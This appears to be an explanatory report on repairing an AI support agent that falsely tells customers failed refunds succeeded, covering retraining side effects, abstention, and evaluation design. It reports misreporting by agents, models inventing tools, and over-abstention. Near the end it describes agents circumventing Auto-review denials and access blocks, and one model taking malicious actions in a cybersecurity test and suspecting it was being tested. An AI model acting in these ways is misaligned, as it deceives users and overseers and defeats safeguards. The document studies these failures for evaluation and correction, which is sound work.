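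The retailer's refund tool returns an error. If the harness relabels that error "ok" before the model receives it, correcting the label may remove much of the fault.

A tool change can still cause harm in the conversations it reaches. If engineers label every unfinished refund "failed", the agent will tell customers that pending refunds have failed and may issue them again. Rewriting the tool's description has a wider effect, because the model receives that text in every conversation. Retrieving ten policy passages instead of three may supply a missing rule, but the agent may also misread one of the extra passages.

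### One sentence in the prompt

Sethi and colleagues also added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 replies, 92 went from dishonest to honest and one went the other way. The researchers chose the sentence using eight business areas and confirmed its effect on another eight. The declaration was accurate at least 99.7% of the time, so simple code could use it to block false replies. But the tool failed in all 688 requests, so these results do not measure how often the model would declare a failure when the tool had worked.

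A prompt edit helped much less in *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025). The model often invented tools, and telling it to use only the tools provided lowered its rate of tool hallucination only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Sethi and colleagues think their own sentence worked because it named a failure state that the model could report instead of answering, whereas the instruction in *The Reasoning Trap* only prohibited using other tools. That may explain the difference, but the two studies also tested different models and faults.

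A prompt edit can affect conversations that have nothing to do with the fault it was meant to fix. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models given "Unknown" as a possible answer sometimes chose it when they could have answered correctly. Without that option, they got about 66% of those questions right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about a third of the answers they had withheld. When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of the explanations were that the question was unanswerable. A team therefore can't find out whether its agent is too cautious by asking it why it abstained.

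### How fine-tuning damages old knowledge

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied how this affects a model's recall of facts it already knows. They asked models simple questions, such as the capital of France, many times with different prompts. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data, counting each wrong answer as a hallucination.

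Their main results are for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trends.

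Their main remedy is self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and kept a frozen copy. They then continued training on all the facts while penalising the model for moving its word probabilities away from the copy's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}.$$

The first term measures errors on the training examples, the second measures the distance from the copy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before.

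When a model doesn't need new facts, a team can instead update only its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. In the same experiment, this kept held-out accuracy at 93% while the model learned only about 1% of the new facts.

Both remedies also reduced the loss of factual accuracy when the model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy 7.4 points below its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. However, the model followed instructions slightly less well after attention-only training. A model judge preferred its answers to a reference 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.3% after self-distillation.

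To find out why new facts displace old ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million realistic names, but by at most 4 after training on a million identifiers. If the model had simply run out of capacity, the two sets should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

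They explain this by treating the model as a memory in which each fact has a key, the model's internal representation of its subject. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to

$$\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle,$$

the overlap between the two keys. Random identifiers overlap little with the names of real cities, so learning about them does less harm.

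The retailer should therefore check its 200 corrected conversations for facts the model would have to memorise. If a corrected reply promises the money within five working days, and neither the instructions nor a tool result gives that figure, training teaches the model both the figure and the habit of stating things without support. The retailer should not expect a 15-point loss, though, because it has far fewer examples and most of what a good reply needs is already in the conversation.

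### Smaller steps on unfamiliar material

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, reduced forgetting by changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Under some assumptions about the model, they prove that the damage a small step can do to old abilities is at most roughly proportional to

$$\eta\sqrt{L},$$

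where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the current batch of training examples. Their method, FINCH, keeps this product constant by setting the rate to $\kappa/\sqrt{L}$, up to a maximum, where the constant $\kappa$ controls the overall pace. The model therefore takes small steps on unfamiliar material and larger ones once it has nearly learned it. The training data and objective stay the same.

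In one task, Qwen3-4B learned facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%, but lowered its scores by 9.8 points on HaluEval and 13.9 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer true answers to common misconceptions. With FINCH, the model reached 83.3% on the new questions, gained 3.3 points on HaluEval and lost only 2.6 on TruthfulQA. A fixed low learning rate also reduced forgetting in general, but accuracy on the new questions reached only 65.8%.

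In HaluEval, a model has to identify the hallucinated answer in a pair, so the 9.8-point loss means the model got worse at recognising hallucinations, not that it produced more of them. The pattern held only partly for the other two tasks, chemistry and Galician. Even with FINCH, the model's stated confidence still became a worse guide to whether it was right.

### Truthfulness and refusal

Reducing hallucination can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested two existing methods that make a model more truthful by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. Both improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to factual questions but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

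The researchers traced this to the model's attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. They switched off one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of true and false answers changed, along with those of refusals and harmful replies. Some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals, so reducing their influence weakened both.

Fine-tuning on harmless data had a similar effect. After ordinary training on commonsense questions, Llama's rate of unsafe replies on one test rose from 0.8% to 9.2%. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest, the rate rose only to 2.9%.

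Mahmoud and colleagues' remedy is to identify the internal features connected with refusal and remove from each training step $g$ the part that would alter them:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g).$$

With this method, the unsafe rate was 0.6%, and the model averaged 75.1% on seven reasoning and language tasks, compared with 76.4% for LoRA. The paper reports a gain of about 19 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but its task scores imply a gain of about 6. The researchers also tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

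The retailer's training may not weaken refusal as much. In one of the experiments, a gentle adjustment improved truthfulness by about one point and increased unsafe replies by one to three points. Only stronger adjustments caused serious damage. The study used general factual questions, and nobody has shown that reporting a tool's error depends on the same heads.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

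In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Any fault that the grader doesn't check for can therefore survive or spread. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent tried to deliver audio clips by a route it did not yet have permission to use, and the tool rejected the call. In one attempt the agent apologised, and in another it falsely claimed to have delivered the clips. Both attempts later succeeded by a different route. The scoring code checked only the final state, so both earned full reward and the scores did not steer training towards the truthful reply.

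Smyth and colleagues suggest that training of this kind may explain some of the overclaiming they found in frontier agents. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always finishes them, learning to finish a task earns the same reward as learning to make it look finished. The two habits lead to different behaviour only when the tasks become harder. This explanation is plausible, but their measurements of already trained models cannot test it.

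Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools by reinforcement learning and tested it on requests that required a tool it did not have. It invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases before training and 90.2% afterwards. Training on mathematics problems alone also raised the rate, so practice with tools was not the only cause.

The researchers attribute the increase mainly to reasoning. When they trained the model to call tools without reasoning first, the rate rose only to 41.4%. But that version also learned less, so some of the gap in hallucination may reflect how much each version had learned. Its task score rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the version that reasoned reached 0.45. The effect of reasoning was also much smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whose rate was 5.1% with reasoning off and 8.8% with it on.

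Yin and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of good and bad replies. The good replies used the tool if it was available and otherwise stated that it was missing. The hallucination rate fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the task score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion from one training method on one model.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning could reduce a model's refusals of unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The models had become overconfident partly because their training included too few problems where abstaining was right.

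### Too much caution

Training can also make a model abstain too often. All 200 of the retailer's corrected conversations contain a failed refund, so the model may learn to report failure every time. The training set, like the tests, needs successful refunds too, including some where the first attempt failed and the second worked.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes the same danger in reinforcement learning. The model earns its reward just by abstaining when the evidence is insufficient, but when the evidence is sufficient it has to choose to answer and also get the answer right. If training includes too few difficult but answerable questions, the model drifts towards abstaining. The remedy is to add irrelevant passages to answerable questions, so that the model learns to answer despite them. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), however, reinforcement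 learning improved a model's handling of unanswerable questions with only a small rise in wrongful refusals.

A model's caution is hard to adjust once it has been trained to abstain. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights with widely different rewards for abstaining. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 points across these rewards. They recommend training only for accuracy and using a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold, so that a team can change the threshold without retraining. When both approaches answered the same share of questions, their method's error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than that of the best of the three abstention-training methods, and it did better in 17 of 27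 comparisons.

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, uses a similar outside decision to limit the loss of correct answers. The method, ReFrain, works on a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images:

1. A small classifier reads the model's scores for the first word of its answer and estimates whether the question is answerable.
2. The team chooses how many previously correct answers it is willing to lose. It then sets the strictest threshold that stays within this budget on a separate set of questions.
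3. If the estimate falls below the threshold, software replaces the answer with "none of the above". Otherwise the answer stands.

Zhang tested several ways of adding abstention to the same version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

| Method | Unanswerable questions on which it abstained | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
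| No added abstention | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| ReFrain's classifier at its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on abstention | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

Each lost answer is a negative flip, a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Fine-tuning caused far more of these than ReFrain, but it also recognised more unanswerable questions and corrected some errors, whereas ReFrain cannot correct errors. Fine-tuning did better on a new set of images than on the first, losing 4 correct answers, correcting 5 wrong ones and abstaining on 71.0% of the unanswerable questions. On the new set, ReFrain with the 0.5% allowance lost none and abstained on 66.1%. The choice between them depends on how much harm a lost answer does compared with a wrong one.

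Losses can also exceed the budget. When Zhang allowed losses of 1%, the main test showed 1.24%. Zhang trained the underlying model only once, and multiple-choice questions are much simpler than customer conversations. The retailer could still use the principle by setting a threshold for handing conversations to a person and checking how many previously correct replies that threshold would withhold.

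### How far small-model results go

Most of the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on single questions or single tool calls. Prashant and colleagues state that they tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave larger models and agent tasks to future research. The experiments show that these side effects can happen, and some give good evidence of how, but they can't be used to predict how strong the effects would be in a large deployed agent.

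Retraining might cause fewer side effects in a larger model. In Kaplan and colleagues' theory, interference falls as the model's internal representations gain dimensions, because keys for different subjects have more room to stay apart. But even a small change in behaviour has more chances to matter in a long conversation, and larger models can still have the underlying faults. Sethi and colleagues found the same kind of dishonest reply in gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights, but they studied untrained behaviour and tool results, so their finding is not evidence about the side effects of retraining.

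### Retraining or a narrower fix

One advantage of narrow fixes is that a team can see what they do. The retailer can read every message a new check would stop and switch the check off if it causes trouble. A clearer error message also remains useful if the retailer changes models. Retraining, by contrast, might change any reply. Some of the remedies above also require access to the model's weights or training process, which a retailer using another company's model may not have.

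Retraining's wide effect is also its main advantage. No list of phrases can cover every way of implying that money is on its way. Blocking a message also doesn't correct the agent's mistake, so the agent may still mark the case as resolved. If the agent tends to report success after any kind of tool failure, the retailer would need a separate check for each tool, whereas training might correct the tendency. Each extra rule in a prompt can also affect unrelated conversations.

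For the refund fault, the narrower fixes should come first, because software can read the refund tool's status and a wrong message about money can do real harm. The team could correct any unclear tool results, add the check in code and test a one-sentence prompt edit, making one change at a time to see which helped. If false reports remain, it can then retrain the model on both failed and successful refunds, and keep the check for messages the new model still gets wrong.

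## Does the fix work on failures it was not built from?

After fine-tuning, the retailer's agent may handle all 200 corrected conversations well only because it has memorised them. The team can test it first on those conversations, then on cases that resemble them less and less, to find out whether it will tell the truth to the next customer whose refund fails and whether it has learned anything about other kinds of failure.

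### A ladder of tests

For each set below, the old and retrained agents both write the next message, and people count the false reports. All the figures are illustrative.

| Test cases | Old agent | Retrained agent | Share of false reports removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 training conversations, cut just before the false report | 110 of 200 (55%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 98% |
| Rewordings of those conversations | 104 of 200 (52%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 92% |
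| New refund errors from the next four weeks | 66 of 200 (33%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 70% |
| Errors from the order-lookup or policy tool | 30 of 100 (30%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 20% |
| Other false reports, such as "I've checked our policy" when the agent hasn't | 12 of 100 (12%) | 13 of 100 (13%) | None |
| Refund errors three months after release | 68 of 200 (34%) | 32 of 200 (16%) | 53% |

The last column is $1 - a/b$, where $b$ is the old agent's rate and $a$ is the retrained agent's. It allows comparisons between sets with different starting rates.

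The old agent misreported the refund in all 200 training conversations in the logs, but in only 55% of them when the team reran it. Like the conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged, these were selected because they contained failures, so the team has to use the old agent's rerun as the baseline. Otherwise it would credit the training with 45 percentage points of improvement that the old agent would have shown anyway.

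The improvement carries over fairly well to new refund errors but almost disappears when another tool fails, where false reports fell only from 30 to 24, a difference that could be chance. The agent seems to have learned what to write when the refund tool returns an error, but not to report tool failures in general. If the team had tested only rewordings, it would have announced a 92% drop in false reports, but the drop for new customers is 70%.

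The last set tests refund errors again after three months, during which products, policies and customers' questions have changed. Suppose the payment provider introduced a new error message in that time, and 40 of the 200 cases contain it. If the retrained agent misreports 16 of those 40 and 16 of the other 160, the fix still works for the old messages, where the misreporting rate is still 10%, but it doesn't cover the new message, where the rate is 40%.

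If the team wants the agent to be honest about all three tools, it can add failed order lookups and failed policy requests to the training data. It can then no longer use those failures to test whether the fix transfers, so it needs a test set less like the training data, such as conversations with a new tool that books courier collections.

### Splitting the data

These results mean something only if the training data contains no near-copies of the later test cases. Suppose a model writes five rewordings of each corrected conversation, making 1,200 conversations in all, and the team puts a random 80% in the training set and the rest in the test set. In general, if each case belongs to a group of $m$ versions and a share $s$ of all rows goes to training, the chance that a test case has at least one relative in the training set is about

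$$1-(1-s)^{m-1}.$$

Here that is $1-0.2^5$, or 99.97%. The team would be testing rewordings while believing they were new cases, and would report a failure rate of about 4% when the rate for new customers is 10%.

The team should instead group related conversations first, then assign each whole group to one side. All versions of a conversation belong in the same group, as do both halves of a pair of opposites. If a customer writes in three times about the same kettle, all three conversations go on the same side, because they share an order, a problem and a way of writing.

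The team should also split by date, training on conversations from before a cut-off and testing on later ones. A random split would put conversations from the same outage in both the training and test sets. It would also let the agent learn from June's conversations before being tested on May's, which can't happen in live use.

For the more distant tests, the team has to keep whole families of failures out of the training data. If even a few training conversations contain a failed order lookup, good results on failed lookups no longer show that the agent has generalised from refunds.

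A subtler leak can happen when the same model writes both the training conversations and the tests. Its invented customers may all open with the same polite phrase, and its tools may report every failure with the words "refund declined". The agent could then learn to be honest only in conversations written in that style, and pass every test without being any more honest with real customers.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *FINER*, a study of hallucination in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They built their tests with Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they used a third model, Phi-4-14B, to write the training data. They also kept the image collections used in the tests out of the training set. OpenAI did something similar when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful help. Half the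 prompts in each test came from an attacker model that had not produced any of the training data. A team that does this can score the two halves separately, and a much better score on prompts from the attacker model used in training is a sign of a leak.

### Measures from research on editing facts

Researchers who edit facts in language models face a similar problem. Model editing replaces a single fact without retraining the whole model, usually by changing a small part of its weights. Researchers usually report three measures. The examples in the table come from a test set in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

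| Measure | What it tests | Example after an edit about Grete Stern's husband | Equivalent for the refund fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Success on the edited case | To whom was Grete Stern married? | A training conversation |
| Generalisation | Success on rewordings | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | The same conversation in other words |
| Locality | No change on unrelated cases | When was the clock tower built in London? | A question about delivery times |

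If $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ are the model before and after the edit, locality is the share of unrelated inputs $x$ for which

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f_{\text{old}}(x).$$

As *HoReN* (2026) points out, this compares the two models' outputs with each other and not with a correct answer. A mistake that survives the edit therefore counts as a success.

A fix could score 100% on all three measures and still fail on every new case, because none of them tests whether the fix extends beyond rewordings. Some researchers therefore add a fourth measure, often called portability, which tests whether the model also updates facts that depend on the edited one. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing the model's answer to who the musician Prince's sibling is. The model should then also change its answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and about the sibling of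 the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found that editing methods did much worse on facts that follow from an edit than on the edited fact itself.

Even the simplest measure has proved unreliable. Yang, Sun and colleagues tested six editing methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The edits succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual procedure, but 38.9% of the time when the models had to write their own answers to ordinary questions they had previously got wrong.

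The usual procedure inflates scores mainly in two ways. It uses teacher forcing, in which the test software supplies the correct preceding words before the model predicts each new one, so an early mistake can't lead to others later in the answer. It also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B generate text until it stopped on its own, the success rate of one method, ROME, fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. In one of their examples, the edit was meant to make the model answer "Mary Kom" when asked who was the first woman nominated to India's upper house. The edited model wrote that Mary Kom was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. The retailer would make the same mistake if its grader read only the first sentence of "Your refund was declined. You should see the money by Friday."

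Another common procedure counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write neither. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that after 1,000 edits, a method called MEND succeeded 51.5% of the time by this standard, but only 1.8% when the model had to write the new answer.

Later edits can also undo earlier ones. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits made one at a time, the success rate averaged about 9% across the methods and models they tested. The retailer will probably fix other faults later, so it should rerun the refund tests after each new round of training.

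Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) confirm the gap in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They let models write freely and had another model judge the answers. The table gives their results, after a long series of edits, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers. AlphaEdit was the best of the methods that changed the model's weights. SCR leaves the weights unchanged and adds the relevant new facts to the model's input.

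| | Edited questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Facts that follow from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

An unedited model should score 100% on locality as defined above, because its answers can't differ from its own. It scored 15.5%, which suggests that this column counts correct answers to unrelated questions instead. If so, AlphaEdit's 8.0% means that the edited model answered about half as many unrelated questions correctly as before, not that 92% of its answers changed. SCR did better on every measure, though Ren and colleagues note that looking up facts makes each answer slower.

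*KLOD* (2026), an editing paper from August, still uses the older procedure of scoring edits with teacher forcing. According to *CRANE* (2026), this procedure can give near-perfect scores to a vision-language model that rejects the edited fact as soon as it reasons freely.

Reporting a failed refund is a habit rather than a fact, so these percentages don't predict how well the retailer's training will work. But the team should still grade complete replies from the deployed agent, and not treat lower training loss or a higher probability for the corrected reply as evidence that the fix works.

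### When the tools change

A fix can also depend on details of the tools used in training. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five published methods for reducing hallucinated tool calls, each tuned on tools with their original names and descriptions. The researchers then changed the correct tool's definition but not its function, for example by renaming a currency tool from `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup`.

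They use two separate rates. The tool-selection rate $S$ is the share of requests for which the model picks a wrong or nonexistent tool. The tool-usage rate $U$ covers only requests for which it picks the right tool, and is the share of these in which it invents an argument name, breaks the tool's required format or supplies a wrong value. The overall rate is

$$S + (1-S)\,U.$$

If a model picks the wrong tool 20% of the time and misuses the right one in 25% of the remaining cases, its overall error rate is 20% + 80% × 25%, or 40%.

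The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gorilla was one of the five methods. RoTTuning, which Qi and colleagues tested separately, trains a model on altered tool and argument names. EscapeGuard is their own fix.

| Change to the tools | No fix | Gorilla | RoTTuning | EscapeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 13.2% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Tool renamed | 50.4% | 58.9% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
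| Description rewritten | 31.5% | 34.5% | 35.2% | 8.1% |
| Arguments renamed (overall rate) | 46.1% | 44.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
| All three changes (overall rate) | 59.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% | 25.4% |
| Similar-looking tools added | 38.0% | 42.3% | 43.1% | 24.3% |
| Mean | 41.4% | 43.4% | 35.8% | 17.2% |

Qi and colleagues say a method shows "hallucination escape" if it lowers the hallucination rate in some versions, raises it in others, and leaves the mean rate over all versions no lower than with no fix. All five methods did this on both models tested.

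The effect on the mean was small, however. The methods lowered the rate by an average of 8.0 points with the original tools. The paper compares this with an increase of 13.5 points, but that is the total over the five changed versions, or an average of 2.7 points each. The mean also weights all six versions equally, although they would not be equally common in live use. On these averages, a method still lowers the overall rate if more than about a quarter of an agent's requests involve the original tools. A retailer that never renames its tools might reasonably use one of these methods, but a company whose customers connect their own tools should not.

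Improving one rate often did not improve the other. The five methods changed the tool-usage rate by at most 1.5 points, even when the unfixed models misused 24% to 28% of correctly chosen tools. Similarly, the retailer could teach its agent to call the refund tool when it should and still find invented reason codes in the calls.

Fixing one request also caused errors on similar ones. Qi and colleagues wrote 120 pairs of questions, such as one about the capital of Brazil and one about its largest city. The two questions in each pair came with the same list of tools but needed different tools from it. When a method corrected the answer to one question, it introduced an error on the other 37% to 50% of the time.

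The researchers attribute this to habits. Even without the list of tools, models tended to call the same tool each time they received a given request. Errors rose sharply when the available tool had a different name from the one the model tended to call. The five methods strengthened these habits, and those that strengthened them most also raised the mean error rate most. This correlation is based on only ten combinations of method and model, but an experiment supports it. One method shifts the model's internal activity in a fixed direction. When Qi and colleagues removed the part of the shift that matched the model's habits, the escape disappeared and most of the original benefit remained.

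RoTTuning improved the model's performance with renamed tools and arguments, which it had been trained on, but worsened it when descriptions changed or similar-looking tools appeared. EscapeGuard leaves the weights unchanged. A detector checks the model's internal activity for signs that its habits conflict with the current tools, and software then directs more of the model's attention to the tool definitions. This lowered the hallucination rate in every version tested. But the researchers had trained the detector on renamed tools, rewritten descriptions and altered arguments, so most of the versions did not test it on a new kind of change. The improvement was smallest with similar-looking tools, which the detector had not been trained on.

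The study covers single requests and wrong tool calls, not false reports in long conversations. The retailer could still use its design by renaming the refund tool in some of the held-out tests and changing "refund declined" to "reversal not permitted". If the agent goes back to announcing refunds that were declined, the fix only taught it to recognise the original wording.

### One benchmark improves and another gets worse

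A single hallucination benchmark can't show whether a fix works on hallucination in general. Xiao and colleagues compared a vision-language model, OmniLMM-12B, before and after training with an earlier method, RLAIF-V. Its score on HaloQuest rose from 39.9 to 62.4, and its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 34% to 29%. But its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.3% on DASH, which asks whether an object is present in an image, and from 54.9% to 53.7% on HallusionBench. Accuracy on two other tests fell by less than half a point, which may be noise. The large improvements were on tests where the model writes its own answer, and the losses were on tests where it judges or chooses one.

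Xiao and colleagues then trained models on pairs of good and bad answers to questions with one false detail. Some questions name several objects, as in "Can you see a cat and a pillar?" when there is no pillar. Others misstate an object's attributes or its relation to another object, or are "what" questions about an object that doesn't match its description. A model scores only if it answers both the true and false versions correctly.

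To measure how well the training transferred to other types of question, they trained InternVL-3.5-8B on one type at a time, using 160,000 examples each time, and tested it on all four.

| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 74.2% | 71.9% | 49.8% | 25.5% |
| Objects | 78.8% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 28.7% |
| Attributes | 71.3% | 76.7% | 56.8% | 26.5% |
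| Relations | 69.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 24.1% |
| "What" questions | 75.9% | 75.3% | 55.0% | 46.5% |
| All four | 76.5% | 78.3% | 64.1% | 36.1% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general habit of rejecting false details. The table partly supports this. When the training and test questions were of different types, accuracy rose in 9 of 12 cases but fell by as much as 5 points in the other 3. The retailer could make a similar table by training one version of its agent on refund errors and another on failed order lookups, then testing each version on both.

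The fix also helped less on questions that were less like the training questions. On the researchers' own relation questions, training on all four types removed nearly half of a larger model's errors, cutting its error rate from 53.0% to 28.8%. On six outside benchmarks that also ask a model to judge or choose an answer, the same training removed only 5% to 22% of the errors.

The training method also mattered. When Xiao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone, accuracy on object questions fell from 74.2% to 37.5%, even though the training included such questions. Accuracy on relations rose to 55.2%. The retailer plans to use supervised fine-tuning, so it should check each kind of refund error separately instead of relying on an average.

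### Tests built after training

One way to keep a test out of the training data is to write it after training finishes. OpenAI did this for two of the alignment tests in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. Both start just after something has blocked an agent during a task, and measure whether the agent tries to get around the block.

In the first test, the block comes from Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in Codex. The denial message includes an instruction not to try anything similar. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Sol mostly did this by retrying a similar command. In the second test, the block comes from the agent's environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

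The two situations are similar, but Astra's results differ. This may be because the agent can read what it must not do in the Auto-review message, but has to infer it from an "access denied" error. If OpenAI had built only the first test, the results would have suggested that the problem was gone.

OpenAI cautions that these tests cover specific ways of disregarding restrictions, and that finding no failures does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. The second test mostly involves low stakes, and both ran without the safeguards used in the live product. OpenAI calls the results "some evidence of generalization", to be read alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that Astra sometimes recognises tests.

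An outside test supports that caution. OpenAI had also planted a tempting but forbidden target in some very hard cybersecurity tasks. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had not trained Astra on planted targets like these, although its training did penalise cheating in other tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute then wrote a similar test, and Astra's result of zero did not carry over. The test simulated a hard cybersecurity task in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions outside its task, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour with real targets could differ.

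The retailer can do the same on a small scale. Once the team has settled on a retrained model, a colleague who has not read the 200 corrected conversations writes 50 new cases in which some tool fails. The team runs the model on them once and records the result. If the team then changes the training in response, the next version is partly built from those 50 cases, so testing it requires new ones.

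## How can damage to other behaviour be detected before and after release?

The retrained agent reports most new refund errors truthfully, but retraining can change any reply. The team therefore also has to check for cases that the old agent got right and the new one gets wrong, because the average score can rise despite such losses.

### Losses behind a higher average

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 ordinary support tasks. The old agent passes 900 of them and the retrained agent 915 (illustrative figures).

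| | Retrained agent passes | Retrained agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent passes | 875 | 25 |
| Old agent fails | 40 | 60 |

The average rose by 1.5 points because retraining repaired 40 tasks and lost 25. Each lost task is a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version loses:

$$P(\text{new wrong} \mid \text{old right}) = \frac{25}{900} \approx 2.8\%.$$

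Some researchers divide by all the tasks instead, which would give 2.5% here. Breaking a task that worked can do more harm than fixing another does good, because customers and staff already rely on what works. If the 25 lost tasks are all questions about delivery dates, the retailer has a new problem that the average does not show.

### Flips that chance produces

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so some flips appear even when nothing has changed. To find out how many, the team runs the old agent on the same tasks twice and compares it with itself. If the agent passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the runs are independent, the expected number of negative flips between two runs is

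$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

Suppose the old agent always passes 850 of the 1,000 tasks, always fails 50 and passes the other 100 half the time. On average, it scores 900, and a second run fails 25 tasks that the first passed and passes 25 that the first failed. The 25 losses after retraining are therefore no more than chance would produce. But if a second run of the old agent usually fails only 5 tasks that the first passed, about 20 of the 25 losses are probably real damage.

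The baseline itself is noisy. In the first case, the number of chance losses would typically fall between 17 and 33, so the team should run the old agent several times. Most teams that compare two versions need this control, which requires only extra runs.

The baseline shows how many flips to expect but not which ones are real. To find out, the team can run both agents ten more times on each of the 25 lost tasks. If the old agent passes a task ten times and the new one twice, the new agent has got worse at it. If the scores are six and five, it probably hasn't. Both agents need fresh runs because the team picked these tasks using a run in which the old agent happened to pass them.

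Comparing a version with itself also exposes faults in the test software. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, tested the ordinary code around an ordering agent without calling the model, so two runs should have matched exactly. Some results differed because orders placed in one run carried over into the next. Until the researchers found this fault, breaking one part of the agent seemed to damage other parts too. They now start each run with a fresh copy of the system.

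### How often updates lose correct answers

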